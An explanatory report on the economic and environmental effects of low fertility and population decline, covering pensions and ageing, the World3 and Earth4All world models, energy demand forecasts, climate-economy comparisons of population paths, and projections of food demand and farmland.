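The demographers Marois and Lutz argue that a country can sustain fertility well below replacement if its people become better educated. According to Nater's summary of their 2026 letter to *Nature Human Behaviour*, they contend that living standards depend less on population size than on how many people work and how much each produces. In rich countries, they say, the fertility rate that maximises material well-being is often around 1.5 children per woman or lower, because each worker has more capital and parents can invest more in each child.

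Marois and Lutz use China as their main example, comparing fertility rates of 0.8 and 1.7 children per woman. At the lower rate, China has fewer dependants per working-age adult until about 2050, because there are fewer children to support. After that, it has more dependants per working-age adult than at the higher rate. But once Marois and Lutz allow for better education and changes in how many people work, they find no major increase in the burden of supporting dependants by 2070, even at 0.8.

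This is a good argument against treating 2.1 children per woman as an economic ideal, but a less convincing case that very low fertility can last. The calculation for China ends in 2070, but a population whose fertility stayed at 0.8 would keep shrinking by more than half each generation. Education can raise productivity a great deal where many older workers had little schooling, as in China, but the gains slow once nearly everyone is well educated. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a smaller world population would produce fewer ideas.

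High fertility also has drawbacks, and more workers do not by themselves make a country richer. The economist Adair Turner, whom Nater also quotes, points out that the working-age population of sub-Saharan Africa grew from 206 million in 1990 to 580 million without a matching growth in good jobs.

### Pensions and care

Ageing will strain public budgets long before any shortage of ideas becomes serious. *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World* (Acemoglu, 2026) gives the expected rise in the number of older people per 100 people of working age.

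| Country | Now | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 39 | 50 |
| China | 21 | 34 |
| United States | 29 | 34 |

When today's workers pay for today's pensions, the tax they need to pay is roughly

tax rate = pension as a share of the average wage × pensioners per worker

If pensions equal half the average wage, everyone of working age has a job and all older people draw a pension, the rise in Italy's ratio of older to working-age people increases the tax rate needed to fund pensions from 19.5% to 25%. If wages rise by 10% over the same period, take-home pay rises by only about 2%. Faster productivity growth makes both workers and pensioners better off, but it doesn't lower the tax rate unless pensions rise more slowly than wages. Later retirement lowers the rate by adding workers and reducing the number of pensioners.

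Health and social care add to the cost. Geruso and Spears estimate that public pensions and health care in the United States cost $3.2 trillion a year. Older people also need nurses and carers, whose work is harder to automate than factory work, so labour-saving technology may do least to relieve shortages in care, where demand is growing fastest.

Total output matters as well as output per person. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, Fernández-Villaverde points out that a country must pay its pensions and service its public debt out of total GDP. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right that technology can keep total GDP steady, the debt becomes no harder to repay, but the number of pensioners still rises. The pressure will be greatest where birth rates are lowest. Acemoglu and colleagues cite UN projections that people aged 65 and over will make up 30% to 40% of the population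 in China, Japan and South Korea by 2050.

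## World models that link population, food and resources

In the forecasts described so far, the world's population shrinks because women have fewer children. It could also shrink because more people die. World models allow for both by calculating population, food, industry and pollution together. If a growing population runs short of food, for example, death rates rise and the growth ends.

The best-known world model is World3, which a team at MIT built for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The Club of Rome is an international think tank concerned with long-term global problems.

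### How World3 works

World3 tracks a few stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down over time. The main ones are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lived pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more babies, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more output, part of which pays for further factories. Other loops slow growth down:

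- **Food:** a larger population has less food per person, which raises death rates. Shortages also draw investment away from industry and into farming.
- **Resources:** as reserves shrink, extraction takes more capital and leaves less for everything else.
- **Pollution:** it shortens lives and reduces harvests.
- **Family size:** couples want fewer children as industrial output per person rises, but the adjustment takes a generation or two.

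Growth overshoots a limit when the response comes late. Suppose a pollutant becomes harmful once yearly emissions pass a certain level, but nobody notices for 20 years. Emissions growing by 3.5% a year would reach about twice the safe level in that time, compared with about 10% above it if they grew by 0.5% a year. Slower population growth therefore reduces the risk of overshoot, although rising output per person can still push emissions up quickly.

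Overshoot leads to collapse when a population damages the resources that limit its size. Deer without predators, for example, can overgraze their range until the soil erodes, and the land then supports fewer deer than before.

### The standard run

The book's "standard run" assumes no major change in how people behave or how the economy works. Industrial output, food per person and population all grow at first. Extracting resources then takes so much capital that investment can't replace worn-out factories, and industrial output falls. Farms and hospitals depend on industry for fertilizer, fuel and equipment, so food per person and health care decline too. Population keeps rising for a while because many people are young and family size adjusts slowly. Eventually hunger and poor health care raise the death rate enough to make population fall.

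The book's graphs have no vertical scales, but *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) gives figures for the modellers' 1992 version. Food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and drops to about 5% of its peak by 2100. Population grows until about 2035, then shrinks by more than half by 2100. The sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington (2022) notes that "collapse" in these scenarios means that later generations are much worse off, not that humanity dies out.

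The modellers assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but exponential growth in use greatly shortens that time. If a reserve would last *S* years at today's rate and use grows at a yearly rate *g*, the reserve runs out after about ln(1 + *gS*)/*g* years. The next table applies this formula with use growing by 4% a year.

| Years of supply at today's use | Years until it runs out |
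|---|---|
| 250 | 60 |
| 500 | 76 |
| 2,500 | 115 |

Doubling the reserve adds only 16 years. For the same reason, more plentiful resources do not prevent collapse in World3. The modellers tested several technological improvements, most of them starting in 1975, and each time growth ended before 2100.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
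| Also, recycling cuts new resource use per unit of output by three-quarters | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output falls by three-quarters | Food shortage |
| All of these, and crop yields double | Pollution |
| All of these, and couples have only the children they want | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

Only a "stabilized world" avoids decline. In that scenario, people also want small families and deliberately limit industrial output.

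### Checks against data

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared real-world data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution, with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. The next table shows how many variables each scenario matched best. If scenarios tied on a variable, it counts for each of them. Two variables matched none of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Outcome | Best match |
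|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | No decline | 3 |

The two best matches disagree about whether a collapse is coming. The count can't settle the question, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2020.

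Herrington found that most of the scenarios' values were within 20% of the data. But all four scenarios underestimated food per person by 10% to 15%, and over the most recent five years their food per person moved in the opposite direction from the data. These errors matter more than their size suggests, because food shortage is one of the main causes of rising death rates in World3, and they are therefore evidence against a crucial part of the model. The scenarios also overestimated deaths and underestimated births, so their populations were 5% to 11% too small.

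In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's parameters, one at a time, to fit eight data series, most of them covering 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with business as usual. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion, but pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the business-as-usual run.

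The model's overall fit improved, but some parts of it became no more realistic. The fitted share of working-age people in the labour force was 102%, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The fit to food data became slightly worse, and the typical error in the yearly growth of food per person was larger than the average growth. Nebel and colleagues point to recent falls in the Human Development Index and an education index as possible signs of a turning point, but the pandemic could explain those falls.

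### Why a good fit cannot date a collapse

Models that fit past data equally well can give different dates for the end of growth. In the resource example above, use grows by 4% a year whether the reserve is 250 or 2,500 years' supply. Fifty years of data would fit both cases perfectly, even though the larger reserve lasts only 55 years longer.

Some of the relationships that cause collapse in the models have little effect until conditions become extreme. The 1972 model assumes that ten times as much pollution would hardly shorten lives, but a hundred times as much would shorten them greatly. The modellers had little evidence for this assumption, and data from a less polluted world cannot test the effect of such high levels.

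The Club of Rome's 1972 book acknowledges that its model is valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would change their behaviour in a crisis. Nebel and colleagues likewise say that their recalibration is valid only while the curves are rising and that the timing of the peaks is unreliable. But the 1972 book also said "with some confidence" that growth would stop within a century unless the system changed. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) argues that World3 was useful for exploring ideas, but that both its makers and its critics treated it as a predictive model.

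World3 is better at showing which combinations of assumptions lead to collapse. Rapid growth, fixed or easily damaged limits and slow responses together produce collapse under a wide range of parameter values. Critics in the 1970s showed that small changes in some parameters could greatly alter a scenario's path. The researcher Graham Turner later repeated their runs and confirmed this, but found that overshoot and collapse still occurred. The model cannot show whether the real world meets its assumptions. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), which presents a much simpler model of the same kind, makes this point about its own results. Only evidence from the real world can show whether resources or the capacity to absorb waste would fail first.

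### What economists think is missing

When a resource becomes scarce, its price normally rises. People then use less of it, switch to substitutes and look for new technologies. World3 has no price mechanism to set off these responses. Nordhaus also objects that the 1972 and 1992 versions rule out continuing technological progress and don't allow plentiful inputs to replace scarce ones.

To show how much these omissions matter, Nordhaus uses a growth model in which labour, capital, land and natural resources can replace one another. Output per person grows at the rate

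[*h* − (1 − *w* − *k*) × *n* − *r* × *μ*] / (1 − *k*)

where *h* is the rate of technological progress, *n* is population growth and *μ* is the yearly fall in resource use. The shares of income that labour, capital and natural resources earn are *w*, *k* and *r*.

In Nordhaus's example, labour earns 60% of income, capital 20%, and land and resources 10% each. Population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 0.5% a year. Without technological progress, output per person falls by about 0.3% a year. Progress of 0.25% a year would stop the fall, and the historical rate in rich countries has been 1% to 2%.

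In the same formula, if population shrinks by 0.5% a year, output per person rises very slightly even without technological progress, because each person has more land. Fewer people might also produce fewer new ideas, but the formula leaves out this effect because it takes the rate of progress as given.

Nordhaus's result also depends on his model's assumption that labour and capital can replace resources without limit. He concedes that if some resource is essential and technology doesn't improve, decline is unavoidable, because prices can signal absolute scarcity but can't prevent it. In that case, the resource's share of income should rise toward 100%, but Eden and Kuruc found no such rise for natural resources as a whole.

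Pollution is harder to dismiss, because polluters often don't pay for the damage. Nordhaus considers a pollutant that builds up until it causes a catastrophe. The highest output the world can sustain is

*Y*\* = *a* × *P*\* / *v*

where *P*\* is the dangerous amount of pollution, *a* is the share that nature removes each year and *v* is emissions per unit of output. Halving emissions per unit doubles the sustainable level of output, but only if governments or markets give firms a reason to make the cuts.

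Defenders of World3 say real prices are a poor guide to environmental costs. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil-fuel subsidies, including indirect ones, amount to 6.4% of world GDP. The modellers also point to their scenarios with rapid technological change. Nordhaus had replied that one-off improvements, such as doubling resources or crop yields, are no substitute for continuing progress.

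The 2004 comprehensive technology scenario partly answers that objection by assuming technological progress of 4% a year. The technology's cost eventually causes a moderate decline, but not a collapse. This supports Nordhaus's view that the outcome depends on technology, although Herrington considers the assumed progress highly optimistic. That progress would have to cut pollution to about half its 2000 level by 2040.

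### Earth4All: decline through prosperity

Earth4All is a newer world model in which population falls mainly because people become richer. The Club of Rome commissioned the work as a follow-up to its 1972 book, according to The Irish Times' *World ‘population bomb’ may never go off as feared, finds study* (2023).

In the model described in *People and Planet* (Callegari and Stoknes, 2023), birth rates depend on GDP per person, which stands in for women's education, access to contraception and social mobility. The modellers estimated the relationship from data for ten world regions since 1980. Birth rates fall as incomes rise, but the effect weakens above about $15,000 a year per person. Without a lower limit, the relationship would drive births almost to zero and humanity to extinction before 2300, so the modellers set a minimum birth rate based on current data.

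| Scenario | Peak population | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Too Little Too Late | About 8.8 billion | 7.3 billion |
| Giant Leap | About 8.5 billion | About 6 billion |

In the "Too Little Too Late" scenario, the trends of 1980 to 2020 continue and population peaks near mid-century. Average income rises to $42,000 by 2100, but inequality grows and the world warms by about 2.5°C. The "Giant Leap" scenario adds strong policies to end poverty, reduce inequality, empower women, reform farming and switch to clean energy. Income per person in 2050 is 13% higher than in the first scenario, and the population peaks lower and shrinks faster.

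Callegari and Stoknes also estimate that if everyone consumed the same amount, up to 12.5 billion people could have a minimum standard of living in 2080 even under current trends, though environmental damage would continue. They conclude that unequal distribution is a bigger problem than population size. But their estimate averages separate limits for food, electricity, income and social spending, so plenty of electricity can offset a shortage of food in the calculation.

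Demographers have been sceptical. Leo van Wissen of the Dutch demographic institute NIDI objects in *Which world population projection should we trust* (2023) that the model relies heavily on income, which is even harder to forecast than population. He finds forecasts based on education more plausible.

Jane O'Sullivan criticises Earth4All more sharply in *The imaginary world of Earth4All's low population projections* (2023), written for The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations. She argues that smaller families help countries grow richer more than growing richer leads to smaller families, and that family-planning programmes did most to bring birth rates down. She also finds the results for sub-Saharan Africa implausible. Births there fall from about 35 per 1,000 people a year to about 6 by 2100, and to about 2 in the Giant Leap scenario, while South Korea had about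 5 in 2025.

Earth4All's low population forecast may prove more accurate than its explanation for it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast a similar peak, but birth rates are very low in middle-income countries such as Thailand and Colombia, which shows that income alone is a poor guide to how far births will fall.

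## Energy demand and climate models

Unlike World3 and Earth4All, most energy and climate models use a population forecast as an input and calculate how much energy those people would use. Fewer people would use less energy, all else equal, but the difference stays small for decades. People will probably have released most of their future carbon emissions before the difference becomes large.

Energy demand is the product of three numbers:

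energy demand = people × income per person × energy per unit of income

World energy demand rose from 416 exajoules in 2000 to 654 in 2024, according to *Context and scenario design*, a chapter of the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook. (One exajoule a year is roughly half a million barrels of oil a day.) The world's population grew by about a third in those years and energy use per person by 18%, so population growth accounts for about three-fifths of the increase.

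That share exaggerates the role of population, because most of the population growth was in poor countries, where each person uses little energy. The same problem affects forecasts. In the UN's medium variant, the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, including China and Japan, lose almost half their people by 2100, while most of the growth is in poorer countries. Suppose each person in those 63 places uses 130 gigajoules a year and everyone else uses 61, which roughly matches today's total. If neither figure changed, energy demand would grow by only 8% by 2100, compared with 25% for world population.

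### How much of the gap reaches energy demand

The next table compares the United Nations' medium and low variants, which differ by half a child per woman.

| Year | Medium variant (billions) | Low variant (billions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 9% |
| 2060 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 11% |
| 2100 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 31% |

At first, lower fertility reduces energy demand by less than it reduces population, because most of the people never born would still have been young. In 2053, the low variant has roughly 860 million fewer people than the medium variant, but only about 200 million fewer aged 20 or older. If the medium variant has 5.5 billion people of working age by then, the low variant's workforce is less than 4% smaller. If output follows the number of workers, income per person would be about 6% higher, and energy demand would be 4% to 9% lower.

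By 2100, the missing people would have been up to 76 years old, and the workforce is about a third smaller. Most of the 31% population gap should then show up in energy demand. Income per person could be a few percent higher or lower, because a smaller population has more capital per worker but produces fewer new ideas. If energy use rises by 0.7% for each 1% rise in income, 5% higher income per person would narrow the demand gap to 29%, and 5% lower income per person would widen it to 34%.

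Ageing probably lowers demand a little further. In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, Kuruc (2026) notes that people's income, spending and emissions peak during their working years. But cheaper energy would encourage each person to use more.

Energy efficiency could affect demand as much as population does. If energy use per unit of income fell by an extra 0.5% a year from 2024 to 2100, demand in 2100 would be 32% lower, which is about the same as the full effect of women having half a child fewer on average.

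### What energy outlooks assume

All the scenarios in the IEA's 2025 outlook assume the same population and GDP, so comparing them shows the effects of policy and technology but not how sensitive demand is to population. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* describes the main scenario, in which energy consumption grows by 1% a year to 2035 and oil demand peaks at 102 million barrels a day around 2030. If governments add no policies to those already in force, consumption grows by 1.3% a year and oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050, according to the IEA's *Expanding the world we know*.

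AEI's *Watch Those Assumptions* points out that the IEA lowered its assumed population for 2050 by about 100 million in a single year. That is only about 1% of the total.

The scenarios in the newest edition, from November 2026, again differ by policy. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios hardly changed, even though the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. Carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

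Forecasts of fuel use in 2050 also differ by far more than the population variants do. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares scenarios from agencies and oil companies. In those without ambitious new climate policies, natural gas use in 2050 is 7% to 56% above its 2024 level.

In *Will falling populations reshape energy demand?*, published by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Flowers, Thompson and colleagues forecast that world energy demand will peak at 717 EJ in 2035 and fall to 672 EJ by 2060. Under the UN's central population projection, demand would peak about half a century before population does, and energy use per person would fall from about 81 gigajoules today to 67 in 2060.

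Wood Mackenzie's economists consider the decline in fertility a serious risk to this forecast. "This is not a tail risk," says one of them, Peter Martin, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*. They don't say how much lower demand would be, but if each person still used 67 gigajoules in 2060, demand would be 11% lower in the low variant, at about 600 EJ. Flowers and colleagues still expect most sources of demand to hold up until then, because even the low variant has about 700 million more people in 2060 than today.

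A lower birth rate is slow to reduce the number of energy users. In 2025, for example, China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people, compared with the UN's projection of 6.2, but its population was only 9.6 million (0.7%) below the projection.

Climate researchers mostly feed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) into integrated assessment models, which calculate energy use, emissions and warming. Comparing the pathways doesn't isolate the effect of population, because income, technology and lifestyles differ too. For example, SSP1 and SSP5 have almost the same low population, but SSP1 describes a shift to sustainable living, while SSP5 describes rapid growth based on fossil fuels. Despite its low population, SSP5 has very high emissions and uses far more energy than SSP1.

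### Energy use where populations are shrinking

Pielke (2026) reports in *Does Peak Population Mean Peak Energy?* that Japan's energy use has fallen since its population began to decline around 2010. Population decline accounts for only part of the drop, because energy use per person has also fallen. Japan had lost only about 3% of its people by 2024, which alone would lower demand by about 3%. Energy supply changed too. Japan shut down all 54 of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and had restarted only 15 by early 2026.

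Russia, Poland and Romania have also had shrinking populations for more than a decade. Pielke knows of no country where population fell for that long while energy use per person rose. So few cases are weak evidence of what would happen in a poorer country. China may become the first exception. Its population has been falling since 2022, yet it was the main source of growth in world coal demand after 2019, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*.

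India shows why energy demand could keep rising after a population peaks. The UN expects India's population to peak in the early 2060s. Pielke estimates that only about a tenth of Indians have incomes and energy use above the world average, which leaves more than 1.3 billion below it. If those people raised their use from 25 to 80 gigajoules each, about today's world average, they would add 72 EJ, almost exactly the amount the low variant would remove from world demand in 2060. Worldwide, 730 million people still have no electricity, and nearly two billion have no clean way to cook.

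Demand for cooling grows with both income and temperature. Evans reports that cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy that the IEA expects over the next decade. Useful energy is the heat, cold, light and motion that people get from fuel and electricity. Pielke cites projections that the number of air conditioners will more than double in 25 years, and air travel by 2050. These projections depend on rising incomes, so slower economic growth would lower them.

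Data centres depend even less on the number of people nearby. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) attributes less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to them, though their share is much larger in some countries. Flowers and colleagues expect a shortage of workers to encourage automation, which would raise electricity use. A shrinking workforce could therefore use more electricity per worker while using less oil and gas overall.

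### Two populations with nearly the same warming

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much warming a smaller population would prevent and compares this with the loss of productivity that depopulation would cause.

The "Depopulation" path follows the UN's 2022 medium projection until 2100, after which fertility in every country moves to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2021. In the "Stabilization" path, fertility rises immediately to replacement in countries below it, and falls to replacement and stays there in the others. The world's population then levels off at about 13.5 billion. No real policy could raise births so quickly, so the comparison is meant as an upper limit. Even so, the gap between the paths doesn't exceed 10% until 2080. The Stabilization path has 17% more people in 2100 and 90% more in 2200, when the difference is over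 six billion people.

The economists put both paths into DICE, a climate-economy model that William Nordhaus developed. It works in four steps.

1. Workers, capital and technology produce output.
2. Output causes carbon emissions, at a rate per dollar that declines over time.
3. The emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet.
4. Warming damages the economy, roughly in proportion to the square of the temperature rise.

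They made three changes. Productivity grows according to Jones's equation for ideas, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.1. Only people of working age count as workers. Emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, rise in proportion to population. Emissions per dollar are the same in both paths, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from a larger population developing clean technology sooner.

| Assumed cuts in emissions | Warming by 2200, Depopulation | Warming by 2200, Stabilization | Difference |
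|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (about 2°C by 2100) | – | – | Under 0.001°C |
| Current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C | 0.08°C |
| Current policies, with 11 separate regions | 4.17°C | 4.29°C | 0.12°C |
| Very slow | 5.89°C | 6.36°C | 0.47°C |

Stabilization adds people mainly in countries with low fertility, which tend to have high emissions per person, and it makes China's population in 2100 more than twice as large as under Depopulation. The regional version accounts for this, which raises the temperature difference between the two scenarios by only 0.04°C.

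Under current policies, Stabilization has 1.9% more warming than Depopulation in 2200, and therefore less than 4% more climate damage. If climate damage costs 10% of output, the extra people raise that cost by about 0.4% of output. Productivity is about 3% higher under Stabilization in 2100 and more than 10% higher in 2200, and the share of people of working age is about 5% higher in the long run.

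These gains come only in the long run. For several decades, the cost of raising more children lowers income per person, as Weil also found for the United States, so people alive today would bear some of that cost.

### The timing argument

The temperature difference is small because emissions per person should fall before low fertility has much effect on population. In the IEA's 2025 outlook, yearly emissions fall from about 38 billion tonnes to below 30 billion by 2050. Based on the UN's population figures, emissions per person would fall from 4.7 to about 3.1 tonnes while the population is still growing.

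Sustainability by Numbers' *Population growth or decline will have little impact on climate change* checks the result with round numbers. In 2050, the Stabilization scenario has about 250 million more people than the Depopulation scenario. At four tonnes of CO₂ each, the extra people emit a billion tonnes a year, but humanity will have emitted about 2.8 trillion tonnes in total by then. In 2100, the gap is nearly two billion people, but each emits only about one tonne a year. Warming depends on cumulative emissions and rises by roughly 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes, so an extra one or two billion tonnes a year would take a century or more to add that much.

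A formula from Budolfson and colleagues shows what the result depends on. If population grows at a yearly rate *g* and emissions per person fall at a rate *d*, then total emissions in year *t* are

*E*(*t*) = *E*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−(*d*−*g*)*t*</sup>

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is today's level. Adding up all future years gives

future emissions = *E*<sub>0</sub> / (*d* − *g*)

Past emissions equal about 50 years of emissions at today's rate. The next table applies the formula to a population that shrinks by 0.2% a year and to one that stays constant.

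| Yearly fall in emissions per person | Future emissions, shrinking population | Future emissions, constant population | Increase in past and future emissions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 20 years' worth | 21 years' worth | 1% |
| 1.8% | 50 | 56 | 6% |
| 0.8% | 100 | 125 | 17% |

Slow decarbonisation makes population matter more, because emissions are still high when the two populations have drifted apart.

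The economists compare the UN's central path with a larger population, but many forecasters now expect a smaller one. A rough calculation shows how much the UN's low variant would reduce warming. Suppose emissions in the medium variant stay at 40 billion tonnes a year until 2050, then fall steadily to 10 billion in 2100, and each year's emissions are lower in the low variant by the same percentage as population. People would then emit about 250 billion tonnes less by 2100, which would reduce warming by a little over 0.1°C. Even this is probably too high, because the difference in population would at first be mostly children, who emit less than adults.

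### If emissions fall slowly

With very slow decarbonisation, the larger population adds 0.47°C by 2200, raising warming from 5.89°C to 6.36°C. If damage grows with the square of warming, that increases it by 17%. If climate damage already cost a quarter of output, the extra warming would cost another 4% of output. Kuruc, one of the five economists, puts the worst case at a third of a degree and says so small an addition would probably be inconsequential in a world already six degrees warmer, which seems too relaxed.

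That is still less than the gain in productivity. Budolfson and colleagues ran 192 versions of the model, combining different policies, climate models, damage estimates and assumptions about innovation. In some versions, warming lowers economic growth directly, or damage is so severe that people are poorer in 2100 than today. Population stabilization eventually leads to higher income per person in all 192 versions.

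The small temperature difference is more certain than the net gain in income. The difference is small because population changes slowly and emissions per person are falling. The net gain in income also depends on people remaining an important source of new ideas. If AI took over most research, a larger population would add much less to productivity, and even minor climate damage could outweigh that benefit.

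### Paying for carbon removal

A larger population could even leave the planet cooler in the very long run, if people learn to remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The amount already in the air doesn't depend on how many people are alive to remove it. Suppose a larger population emits 200 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than a smaller one, but can later afford to remove four billion tonnes more each year. After 50 years of removal the two are level, and from then on the larger population has less carbon dioxide in the air. When Budolfson and colleagues included carbon removal from 2150 in the model, temperatures under the two populations became equal about 60 years later.

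Kuruc extends the argument to other projects with fixed costs. A sea wall for an American city costs the same whether the country has 100 million people or a billion, so each taxpayer in a smaller country pays more. Removing a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne would cost $10,000 per person in a world of ten billion people and $20,000 per person in a world of five billion.

The argument is weaker for clean energy in general. Research into better batteries is a fixed cost, but a smaller population needs fewer batteries, solar panels and power lines. The case for carbon removal depends on voters being willing to pay for a technology that is expensive today. Kuruc suspects that ageing electorates would be less willing, because younger people report more concern about the environment and have longer to live with the damage. He calls this reasoning speculative and gives the counterexample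 that limits on fishing are easier to accept when fewer people share the catch.

### The case for environmental relief

Other economists expect a smaller population to help the climate much more. Gregory Casey and Oded Galor calculated in 2017 that lower fertility could reduce yearly emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues reply that even a cut of that size can matter little. If emissions have fallen to ten billion tonnes a year by 2100, a 35% cut would save 3.5 billion tonnes a year, compared with the more than three trillion tonnes people would already have emitted.

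They also object that some studies let population change too fast. Reyer Gerlagh and colleagues, for example, compared worlds with 8 and 12 billion people in 2060, while the UN's 95% interval for that year runs from 9.7 to 10.7 billion. The criticism is fair for the 12 billion figure, but 8 billion is less implausible than it looks, because Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak at only about nine billion, well below the UN's interval.

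Pielke argues that climate forecasts are too pessimistic because their population figures are out of date. In the scenario researchers have used most over the past decade, the world's population is 12 billion in 2100 and still rising. Pielke reran a more moderate scenario, SSP2-4.5, with newer figures for population and economic growth, and found much less warming by 2100.

The first point is sound, but the second needs qualification. The original SSP2 had 8.9 billion people in 2100, fewer than the UN now expects, so updating it to the UN's central projection would raise emissions. The lower warming must therefore come from a smaller population than the UN projects, slower economic growth, or both. Pielke asks how much warming to expect now that forecasts have changed, while Budolfson and colleagues ask how much a change in birth rates from today could still alter that warming.

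Population decline may be more likely to ease other environmental problems. Budolfson and colleagues leave out wildlife and most air and water pollution. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but many rivers recover soon after people stop polluting them, so a smaller population would help them whenever it arrived. Kuruc replies that environmental rules matter more than population size. Small bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some countries with large populations have cleaned up their air and water. A small population doesn't guarantee a healthy environment, but under the same rules, fewer people would usually still do less damage.

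## Food demand, farmland and farm labour

Crops and pasture cover more than a third of the world's land, so a smaller population could help nature most by needing less farmland. This benefit will come slowly, because world food demand will probably grow for decades, and richer diets could keep it rising for some time after population peaks. The amount of farmland needed depends on crop yields and meat consumption as well as the number of people.

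### Why the predicted famines did not come

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population can keep doubling while harvests grow only by fixed amounts, so hunger must eventually limit the number of people. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer people.

*Land-use futures in the shared socio-economic pathways* (Popp, Calvin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the world's population rose from 3.3 to 6.5 billion between 1965 and 2005, while the daily food supply rose from 2,310 to 2,763 kilocalories per person. Total food supply therefore grew about 2.4-fold. Average cereal yields grew 2.5-fold between 1960 and 2005, from 1.3 to 3.3 tonnes per hectare, so farmers needed little extra land.

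India's cropland also grew far more slowly than its demand for food. Between 1960 and 2010, its population grew more than 2.5-fold and the average Indian ate a sixth more, but cropland expanded by only 5%, according to *Peak Farmland and the Prospect for Land Sparing* (Ausubel, Wernick and Waggoner, 2012). India imported more than 6% of its cereals in the 1960s, but was a net exporter of wheat in 11 of the years from 1990 to 2009.

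Malthus's reasoning fitted the evidence of his time. *Food systems transformation would reshape global agriculture* (Gibson, Sundiang and colleagues, 2026) compares farmland with population over 2,000 years. From the eleventh to the thirteenth century, population grew by 41% and farmland by 45%. In the era of fossil fuels and the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yielding crop varieties, fertilizer and irrigation from the 1960s), population grew by 358% and farmland by only 94%. Even in the United States, maize yields stayed at about 1.5 tonnes per hectare from 1866 to the 1930s, then climbed to 10 tonnes by 2004. Slower population growth since the 1960s also helped limit the need for new farmland.

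Farmland is no longer scarce enough to earn its owners a large share of income. Kuruc points out that owners of natural resources, including farmland, together receive less than 1% of US national income.

About 744 million people were underweight in 2010, according to Bodirsky, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) in *The ongoing nutrition transition thwarts long-term targets for food security*. They calculate that bringing all of them up to a normal weight would have raised world food demand by only 1.4%. Poverty and distribution therefore explain today's hunger better than a worldwide shortage does.

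### How much more food people will want

*A meta-analysis of projected global food demand and population at risk of hunger* (van Dijk, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies. Across five scenarios, food demand rises by 35% to 56% between 2010 and 2050. The number of people at risk of hunger could fall by as much as 91% or rise by as much as 8%, so hunger is much harder to forecast than total demand.

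Projections published since then are in the upper part of that range or slightly above it. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports a 2025 estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that farmers must produce about 50% more food, feed and fibre in 2050 than in 2012. Gibson and colleagues combine ten economic models and find that farm output rises by 38% between 2020 and 2050 if current trends continue.

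*Agricultural and food markets* (OECD, 2026), the main chapter of the newest OECD-FAO Agricultural Outlook, forecasts that consumption of farm and fish products will grow by 12.5% over the ten years to 2035. It also forecasts that real prices will stay level or fall, because yields should keep pace with demand.

| Projection | What it measures | Period | Total increase | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
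| Van Dijk and colleagues | Food | 2010–2050 | 35% to 56% | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| FAO, in Down To Earth | Food, feed and fibre | 2012–2050 | About 50% | 1.1% |
| Gibson and colleagues | Farm output | 2020–2050 | 38% | 1.1% |
| OECD | Value of farm and fish products | Ten years to 2035 | 12.5% | 1.2% |

The newer figures include animal feed and other uses, which tend to grow faster than food use, so they are not evidence that forecasters have raised their estimates.

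### More people or richer diets?

In the projection by Gibson and colleagues, population grows by 23% while farm output grows by 38%. Output per person therefore grows by 12%:

1.38 = 1.23 × 1.12

Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share. Population growth accounts for about 64% of the increase in output (ln(1.23) / ln(1.38) ≈ 0.64), and higher output per person for the other 36%. With a constant population, output would still rise by 12%.

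As with energy, this probably overstates the share due to population growth, because most of that growth will be in poor countries, where people eat less meat and waste less food.

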